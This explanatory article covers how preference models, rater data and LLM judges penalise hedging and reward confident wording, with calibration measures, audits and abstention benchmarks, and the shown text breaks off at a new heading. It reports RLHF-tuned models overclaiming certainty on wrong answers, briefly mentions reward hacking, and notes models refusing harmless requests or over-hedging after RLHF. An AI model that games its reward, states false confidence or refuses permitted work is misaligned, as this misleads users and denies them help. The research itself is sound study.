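# Preference models that reward calibrated uncertainty and penalise overconfidence in language models

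## How preference models train language models, and how calibration is measured

A preference model, often called a reward model, is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns one number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers train it on human comparisons between answers, then use its scores as the reward when they train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

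People who compare two answers often cannot check which one is true, and they may lean on how sure each one sounds. If they do, the preference model will learn to score confident wording above doubtful wording regardless of the facts, and the language model will learn to sound sure. Researchers have tried to change the training so that it rewards confidence only when it matches accuracy. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy is called calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

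### From human comparisons to a tuned model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a preference model to them, and then optimise the language model against the preference model's scores. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained the language model to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. For the preference data, which covered 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

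Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a label in such data is closer to one person's judgement than to a fact about the answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives offered, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. On some forms, labellers also rate how much better the chosen answer is, but developers often discard that rating before fitting the preference model.

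To turn votes into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another. If the preference model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4. The gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of comparisons. If the gap were 0, the model would predict an even split, and if it were 2, the model would predict that A wins 88%.

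Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the winner. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor picked A and 1.31 if the contractor picked B. If 73% of people pick A, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss, so fitting pushes predicted win rates towards the real share of votes.

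This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 2.4 therefore means nothing by itself, and in particular is not a probability that the answer is true.

In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the preference model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score:

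reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the current language model gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this step began. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Developers need this penalty because a preference model is reliable only on text like its training data. On other kinds of text, a language model can learn to give answers that score well but that people would dislike, which is one form of reward hacking.

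Three algorithms recur in the experiments on calibration:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes an answer more or less likely according to whether its reward beat the forecast of an additional network, and it limits the size of each change.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the forecasting network and, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, takes its baseline from the scores of a group of answers to the same question.
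- DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips both the separate preference model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss.

DPO training still depends on what the preferences reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat a DPO model as an implicit preference model and test it for bias in the same way as an explicit one.

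Since late 2024, developers have also relied heavily on training in which a program checks the answer. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, an answer of 77 earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, the check is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. The reward doesn't depend on human preferences, so it can't reflect a preference for confident prose. But as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer earns the same reward as an abstention.

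Many developers use both. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, combined checked problems with preference models for general requests. This makes it hard to tell which stage made a finished model overconfident. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that compare the same model before and after one kind of training.

### Measuring calibration on ten answers

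To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It assigns 90% confidence to five of its answers, and four of those are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other five, and two of those are right. Overall, six of the ten answers are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. For example, if half the answers are in a bin with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half are in a bin with 60% average confidence and 40% accuracy, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

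The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it doesn't require bins. Among the five answers at 90% confidence, the four right ones add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 0.85. Among the five at 60%, the two right ones add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each, for a total of 1.40. Dividing the combined total of 2.25 by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

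AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

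Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A model that claims 60% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't show which four are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that always claims 70% and is right 70% of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, accounts for this because it splits exactly into three parts. In the first row of the table, the difficulty of the questions contributes 0.24, separating better answers from worse ones subtracts 0.04, and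 miscalibration adds 0.025. The model that always claims 60% has no miscalibration penalty, but it also gets no reduction for separating its answers.

A real model's confidence scores can also do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Damani and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model, after checked-answer training, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. It got 63% right. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36, which is consistent with a model that gives almost every answer a probability near 100%, with small differences that still track accuracy. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, had an ECE of only 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55. The token probabilities look worse on ECE, the usual headline measure, but they are probably more useful, because a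 developer can rescale inflated probabilities using a batch of checked answers, while rescaling can't fix the probe's weak ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If one group of answers is overconfident by 20 points and an equally large group is underconfident by 20, the errors cancel out if both groups fall in the same bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that ECE estimates are statistically biased and that researchers rarely justify their binning. A small difference in ECE between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated. If a paper reports ECE without AUROC or a Brier score, readers can't tell whether the model has learned more than its own average accuracy.

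### Win rates, word probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers apply the word "calibration" to three different quantities, and success on one does not carry over to the others.

Calibration can be measured on the preference model's own predicted win rates. The model is calibrated if answers it gives a 73% chance of winning a comparison win 73% of the time. Anthropic tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference model picked the better answer 86% of the time. It made three errors with high confidence, and in all three the better answer admitted ignorance while the worse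 one was polished and misleading. One question was about how US presidential elections work. The model scored "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer" far below a fluent account that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win at 250 (it is 270). This is weak evidence, because there were only three cases and Anthropic's researchers had written the bad election answer by hand, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

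A preference model can be well calibrated on win rates and still reward confident wrong answers, because it is calibrated to the choices of raters, who may be mistaken. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know". A perfectly calibrated preference model must then give the wrong answer an 80% chance of winning, which means scoring it 1.39 higher. The language model receives that difference as extra reward for the wrong answer.

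This calibration does not hold under heavy optimisation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split its comparisons in half, fitted a preference model to each half, and trained language models against one while using the other only to score them. The two preference models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the one used for training giving higher scores.

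Recent papers report good calibration for preference models, though they measure somewhat different things. *WildReward* (2026) converted score gaps into probabilities using a two-parameter curve fitted on half of a benchmark, and found an average error under 3% on the other half. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sorted answers into bad, normal and good, and cut ECE on the RewardBench benchmark from 26.7% for an untuned model to 5.2%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) is closest to the definition above, since it trains AI judges to predict the share of annotators who prefer an answer. None of these results measures whether a chatbot expresses the right level of confidence to its users.

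Another quantity is the probability that the language model assigns to its own answer. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and often adjust the result for length. Every language model produces these token probabilities, and they are useful for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. They are harder to interpret after a long chain of reasoning. Damani and colleagues observe that a model typically settles on its answer while reasoning, so it then gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning was shaky.

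The remaining quantity, and the main subject here, is stated confidence, which is how sure the model tells the user it is. Leng and colleagues, for instance, ask a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. In ordinary conversation, a model expresses confidence less precisely, by hedging with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or by declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that users rely on the calibration of stated confidence, because they see the text and not the probabilities behind it. A preference model also scores only the text, so it affects stated confidence more directly than the other quantities.

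Stated confidence and token probabilities can disagree within one model. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared them on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages and English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, and stated confidence was worse in six of seven models. In English there was essentially no difference. Other comparisons have found stated confidence to be better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. Results about token probabilities, which make up much of the older literature, are therefore a poor guide to the calibration of stated confidence.

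Developers publish little about how well calibrated their current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include some.

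## Audits that trace overconfidence to preference data and preference models

### The same model before and after preference tuning

The best-known early evidence that preference tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each letter from A to D with how often that letter was correct. The model was highly calibrated after pretraining on raw text, but much less so after post-training, which includes RLHF. A loss of accuracy can't explain this, because the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

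*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported the problem in a model tuned to be helpful and harmless, and offered the explanation that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whatever gets the most reward. This can happen even if the preference model has no bias towards confident wording. In theory, the reward formula used for InstructGPT is maximised when the language model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 70% to answer A and 30% to answer B, and A is right on 70% of such questions. If the preference model scores A one point higher and β is 0.5, the odds on A grow by a factor of e², from 2.3 to about 17. The language model then gives A a probability of 95%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

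A simple adjustment called temperature scaling partly corrects this kind of overconfidence. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, the temperature, so a temperature of 2.5 would lower the 95% in the example to 76%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that this one value largely repaired calibration on three different tests, but warns that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature can undo. Temperature scaling worked less well in the later *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), where it cut the ECE of a model tuned with DPO from 0.195 to 0.113, still a large gap.

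Post-training usually begins with imitation of example answers, so comparing a model before and after post-training doesn't show that preference training causes miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separated the two steps by comparing the base model Mistral-7B with a version trained by imitation and a version that also went through DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and imitation both minimise a proper loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, while DPO doesn't.

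The results above concern the model's internal probabilities, whereas Leng and colleagues examined stated confidence. They took two public pairs of models, Llama3-8B before and after PPO and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO, and asked each model to rate its confidence after answering questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The ratings were spread across the scale before preference tuning and mostly at the top afterwards. Preference tuning generally improved accuracy, which could justify some increase in confidence. But in wider tests on six datasets, ordinary PPO raised ECE, meaning that confidence exceeded accuracy by a larger margin, and lowered AUROC, meaning that confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

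However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, cites an earlier study in which token probabilities were less well calibrated after RLHF, while stated numerical confidence was better calibrated. The harm to stated confidence may therefore depend on the model and on how researchers ask for the number.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how models express confidence in words rather than in numbers, which most users never ask for. They counted hedges and emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" in answers to 284 MMLU questions. In the second half of 2023, they put each question to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. When the prompt just asked the question, no more than 5% of answers contained either kind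 of phrase. The other 48 prompts asked for reasoning, an expression of certainty, or both, and with these, 20% of answers contained emphatic phrases and 14% contained hedges.

Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, where guessing would score 25%. The emphatic answers were still badly overconfident, because nearly half of those with phrases such as "I'm certain" were wrong. Six of the nine models produced significantly more emphasis than hedging, Claude 2 was more balanced, and two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more than they emphasised.

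To find where the emphasis came from, Zhou and colleagues compared three models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a version trained by imitation, and one trained with RLHF. The base and imitation versions produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the RLHF version did the opposite. LLaMA-2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but Meta trained the chat models with both imitation and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Raising the sampling temperature to its maximum did not restore the hedges. Adjusting temperature can correct overconfident token probabilities, but it evidently doesn't correct overconfident wording, which suggests that something in the reward acts on the wording itself.

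### How preference models score doubt

Zhou and colleagues tested this on an open preference model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with opening phrases taken from real language model answers, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings means that a plain opening is predicted to beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. An emphatic opening would beat a hedged one about 94% of the time. Training a language model to maximise these scores would strongly reward dropping every hedge and, somewhat less strongly, dropping emphasis too.

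However, the responses in this test were fragments that stopped before naming a city. Raters were probably never asked to compare text like that, so the experiment shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

Leng and colleagues worked with complete answers. They used RewardBench, a benchmark in which each question comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. To each question they added an instruction explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and to each answer they appended a line such as "Confidence: 8". High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. They then compared how preference models ranked answers under four conditions:

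- Answer only: the original pair, with no confidence scores.
- Confidence reversed: the chosen answer carries a low score and the rejected answer a high one.
- Chosen with confidence: the chosen answer appears twice, once with a high score and once with a low one.
- Rejected with confidence: the rejected answer appears twice, once with a high score and once with a low one.

When two answers are identical except for their confidence scores, a preference model should favour the high score if the answer is a chosen one and the low score if it is a rejected one. The two models in the main test, ArmoRM (a conventional preference model built on Llama3-8B) and Tulu-2-DPO-7B (a DPO model used as an implicit one), consistently favoured the high score in both cases. They distinguished chosen from rejected answers well in the original pairs, but picked the rejected answer far more often when it ended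 with a high confidence score and the chosen answer ended with a low one.

This test warrants caution for two reasons. A rejected answer on RewardBench is worse than the chosen one but need not be false, so a high confidence score on it isn't always a mistake. Also, as Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the preference models must have been extrapolating from something else in their training data, which could be a preference for assured language or simply for larger numbers.

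In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided numbers because they found that some preference models favour particular points on a rating scale. They tested five preference models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the RewardBench 2 leader at the time, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, known as DeBERTa after its architecture.

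The team first defined how an ideal preference model would rank four answers to the same question:

direct correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ direct wrong.

Direct answers began with "The answer is" and hedged ones with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer in both cases. The ordering is a weak requirement, since any sensible way of scoring confidence would produce it. It doesn't specify how large the gaps should be, although their size determines when hedging is worthwhile.

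All five preference models violated the ordering on questions from four test sets covering school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU and PlausibleQA) and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench). They mostly scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged.

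| Preference model | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points) | How often a hedged wrong answer beat the same answer stated directly (range over four test sets) | Correlation between preferred confidence label and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% | 0.00 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% | 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 3–24% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 6–63% | 0.27 |
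| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 1–10% | 0.35 |

Skywork Llama 8B, the leaderboard's top model, often scored direct wrong answers above hedged correct ones. The hedged correct answer scored higher only 26.5% of the time on the mathematics questions and 46.3% on MMLU, both below the 50% expected by chance.

Preference models might favour overconfident answers because they score some wrong answers as correct, in which case they should prefer the direct versions. Fein and colleagues tested this by separating the questions on which each preference model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those on which it didn't. If the scores reflected the model's own uncertainty, its penalty for hedging should be weaker on the questions it got wrong. For Skywork Llama 8B on MMLU, the penalty hardly weakened, with the direct version of the correct answer beating the hedged version 99.7% of the time when the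 model had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't.

The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA. The direct version won 84.6% of the time on questions the model got right and 23.5% of the time on those it got wrong, so its scores favoured hedging roughly where it was appropriate. This was the only case in which a hedged wrong answer usually beat a direct wrong one. A preference model can therefore reward hedging appropriately at least some of the time, but none of the five did so across all four test sets.

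The last column of the table comes from a separate test, similar to the one that Leng and colleagues ran. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers, noted which label the preference model scored highest, and correlated this with correctness. The Llama-based models had correlations of 0.27 and 0.35, so the label they preferred depended partly on whether the answer was correct. Skywork Llama 8B had the highest correlation but also the second-largest hedging penalty. Scoring confidence labels well evidently doesn't mean that a preference model will score hedging phrases well, so an audit that uses only one format could be misleading.

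DeBERTa's results on complete sentences provide a check on the earlier result with fragments. If a hedge always lowered its score by nearly six points, DeBERTa would have ranked direct wrong answers above hedged ones almost every time. It did so in only 61–73% of cases, so the −1.86 from the fragments probably overstates the penalty it would apply to a real answer. DeBERTa also had the smallest fall in accuracy of the five models, partly because it is a weak scorer and had less accuracy to lose. It got 26.4% on RewardBench 2, while the other four got between 69.8% and 89.4%. The newer and much stronger preference models are more worrying.

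Fein and colleagues tested only one hedging phrase, which made the hedged answers seven words longer than the direct ones. They also found that several of the newer preference models give lower scores to verbose answers, so a small part of the penalty for hedging may be a penalty for length. They reduced the penalty for hedging to almost nothing by removing one direction from each model's internal activations.

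### Hedges in the preference data

Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges and emphatic phrases in the four datasets of comparisons used to train the OpenAssistant preference model: comparisons of answers from WebGPT (an OpenAI model that browses the web), OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

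In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. If anything, the raters mildly disliked emphasis, and they disliked hedges somewhat more.

These differences are statistically significant but seem too small to explain the preference model's scores. If chosen and rejected texts are equally numerous, the figures imply that a hedged text was the chosen one 4.47/(4.47 + 5.02), or 47.1%, of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12. The gap between plain and hedged openings in the test on fragments was 5.9, roughly fifty times larger. In the direct comparisons, plain text had a 9% advantage, which gives a gap of 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how one reads the percentage, still far below 5.9.

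So the counts agree with the scores in direction but can't account for their size. Several things might fill the difference:

- The test used fragments. As the results on complete answers suggest, much of the 5.9 may be an artefact of scoring unfinished text.
- Hedges may go along with other faults. If many hedged texts in the data were evasive or failed to answer the question, the preference model could have learned to treat a hedge as a sign of a non-answer. A fragment that contains a hedge and nothing else would then look like the worst possible case.
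- Averages over four datasets may hide a strong dislike in one of them. The search also matched patterns of words, so it would have counted a "maybe" in a summary of someone's story along with a "maybe" about a fact.

The counts may also exaggerate the raters' bias. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, against 53% for emphatic answers. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often, even without disliking hedges. Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern as a human bias against uncertainty, but they didn't hold correctness fixed when they counted, so the raters may simply have preferred better answers. Separating the two explanations would require showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge.

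Raters who dislike emphasis could still make a model overconfident, probably because plain statements already sound confident. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI agent called Marvin helped players with questions about obscure capital cities. In the first version, 25 participants saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on emphatic openings 89% of the time, on plain ones 86%, and on hedged ones 10%. A language model that stops hedging therefore gains nearly as much trust as it would by claiming to be certain.

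In further versions, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin emphasised only correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. This shows that people can use hedges well when the hedges are informative.

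In this game, overconfidence did more lasting damage to players' accuracy than underconfidence. One group saw five wrong answers stated emphatically during the first 20 rounds. Those players were right 76% of the time during the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% afterwards, although Marvin was perfectly calibrated by then. They also began to trust some hedged answers, all of which were wrong. When Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers, players did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%.

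The groups were small, and all participants were in the United States. The researchers also removed the worst-performing 20% to exclude careless players, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The game measured whether people relied on an answer, while preference data record whether they liked it. Still, the difference in reliance between hedged and unhedged openings is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it.

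### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to grade answers, both to compare models and to produce preference labels. If these judges penalise hedges, a preference model trained on their labels can learn the bias even if no human rater showed it.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on two tasks. In one, the judge used a reference answer to decide whether a model's answer to a question was correct. In the other, it picked the correct answer to an instruction from a pair, without a reference. The researchers rewrote the answers to add either an emphatic phrase or a hedge, chosen from those language models use most, and had people check that the wording was natural. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted, and how often each judge picked the correct answer from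 a pair.

| Judge | Accepted correct answer: plain | Emphatic | Hedged | Picked correct answer from pair: both plain | Only the correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
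| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Most judges ranked the three styles in the same order as the OpenAssistant preference model did, with plain first, emphatic second and hedged last. The penalty appeared in the first task even though the judge had the right answer and only needed to compare. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones, but it still penalised hedges when comparing pairs of answers. Larger judges were generally less affected, so current models may do better than these, which date from 2023 and 2024. But size doesn't always prevent the penalty, as GPT-4o's result in the first task shows.

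Some of this may not be bias. One hedge in the test was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably read as declining to answer. The paper reports results for all hedges together, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from phrases like this.

In the same paper, human judges assessed 100 of the question-answering items, with three people for each style of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, a difference of about one judgement in 300. The judges had reference answers and a clear instruction to judge correctness, while the raters behind preference data usually had neither. If those raters are biased against hedges, it may be because they can't check the facts, and giving them reference answers could then remove much of the bias. The test was too small to settle this, and it didn't include pairs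 of answers.

Hedging can have a large effect on model comparisons. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers and changed nothing else, its win rate fell to 22.8%. A developer who used this judge to choose between models, or to label data for DPO, would select against expressions of doubt.

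### From a biased score to an overconfident model

Most audits examine different systems at each step of the suspected chain from raters to preference model to language model. Zhou and colleagues found more emphatic language in RLHF models from OpenAI and Meta, but took their preference scores from OpenAssistant's preference model, which those companies didn't use. Fein and colleagues tested only preference models, and acknowledge that they didn't examine whether language models pick up the biases during RLHF. They add that the starting model, the algorithm and the method of sampling answers may also matter.

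A large penalty on hedging may also have little effect. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the language model produces, so the penalty rarely applies if the model almost never hedges. The KL penalty further limits how far the wording can change. An audit of scores shows the direction of the incentive, but measuring how much it changes a language model requires training one.

Other stages of training may also contribute to overconfidence. Ulmer and colleagues examined 10,000 examples from each of four datasets used for imitation training, and in three of them emphatic phrases outnumbered hedges. They caution that phrases that could be read either way were the largest group in all but one of the datasets. They also found that 100% is very common among percentages in newspaper text, often in quotations from people expressing complete certainty. A model could learn to sound sure from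 such text before it is trained with a preference model. The imitation-trained GPT-3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested still hedged more than it emphasised, so this can't fully explain overconfidence, but it could explain part of it in other models.

Preference tuning can also make models too cautious. OpenAI reported that after RLHF its models sometimes refused harmless requests or hedged excessively when answering them. It said this can happen when the instructions to labellers are not specific enough. The effect of preferences on hedging therefore depends on what raters are told to reward, and a model that hedges too much about safety may still be overconfident about facts.

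Leng and colleagues come closest to showing a complete link between preference model and language model. They found that one preference model favoured high confidence on rejected answers, and when they trained Llama3-8B against it, Llama's calibration got worse. That decline alone could reflect the general sharpening that any reward produces, so they also trained against a corrected preference model and compared the results, which can support a causal claim.

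There is no equivalent test of the link from the data to the preference model. Such a test would involve changing how often hedged texts win in the training comparisons, fitting a new preference model to the altered data, and measuring whether it penalises hedges less. Zhou and colleagues suggest swapping labels in this way as a possible remedy and warn that it could introduce new biases, but they didn't try it.

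## Tests for miscalibration, hedging and sycophancy in trained models

Audits of preference models show which behaviours the reward encourages, but finding out how a model behaves after training requires testing the model itself. The most useful public figures on current models come from tests that let a model decline to answer.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test run by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its leaderboard reports the percentage of questions a model gets right and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Abstentions are not penalised. The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or only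 partly answered.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads current models on this test, with 79% right and a net score of 67. These scores imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and declines or partly answers the remaining 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one about 57% of the time (12/21), which is its hallucination rate.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. They can't have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly, because with such a low rate that would have put them in the top three by net score, and Fable 5.2 holds all three places at different settings. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and is a very small model if its name reflects its size. A model can evidently achieve a low hallucination rate without much knowledge if it often declines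 to answer.

Which behaviour is better depends on how bad a mistake is. If a model has probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, to its expected net score, so answering raises the expected score whenever p is above 50%. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, compared with 58 for a hypothetical cautious model that gets 60% right and 2% wrong. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the cautious model would score 54 and Fable 43.

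Recent Claude models have become readier to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September and found that it got more questions right than Fable 5 but also answered more of those it didn't know. Multiplying out the published rates gives the share of wrong answers and the net score:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
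| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

Fable 5.1 gained 1.8 points of right answers and 1.8 points of wrong ones, as would happen if a model started answering questions it had an even chance of getting right. These scores come from an earlier set of questions, so they can't be compared directly with Fable 5.2's. Claude Opus 5 changed in the same direction. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but it also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

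Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, confirms the pattern. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score on the public questions was 57, compared with the 43 implied by the Artificial Analysis figures for Fable 5.1. The two testers ran the model with different safeguards and perhaps on different questions, so the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is more trustworthy than either absolute score.

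These figures don't show why the models answer more. A preference for confident answers could cause it, but so could training that rewards answers checked as correct without penalising guessing, or a deliberate choice by the developer. The tests also record only whether a model answered, not how confident it said it was, so a model that says "I'm 55% sure, but I think it's 1847" gets the same mark as one that says "It was 1847". Developers' reports also lack calibration figures, so there is little public measurement of the newest models' stated confidence.

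### Whether hedging phrases track internal confidence

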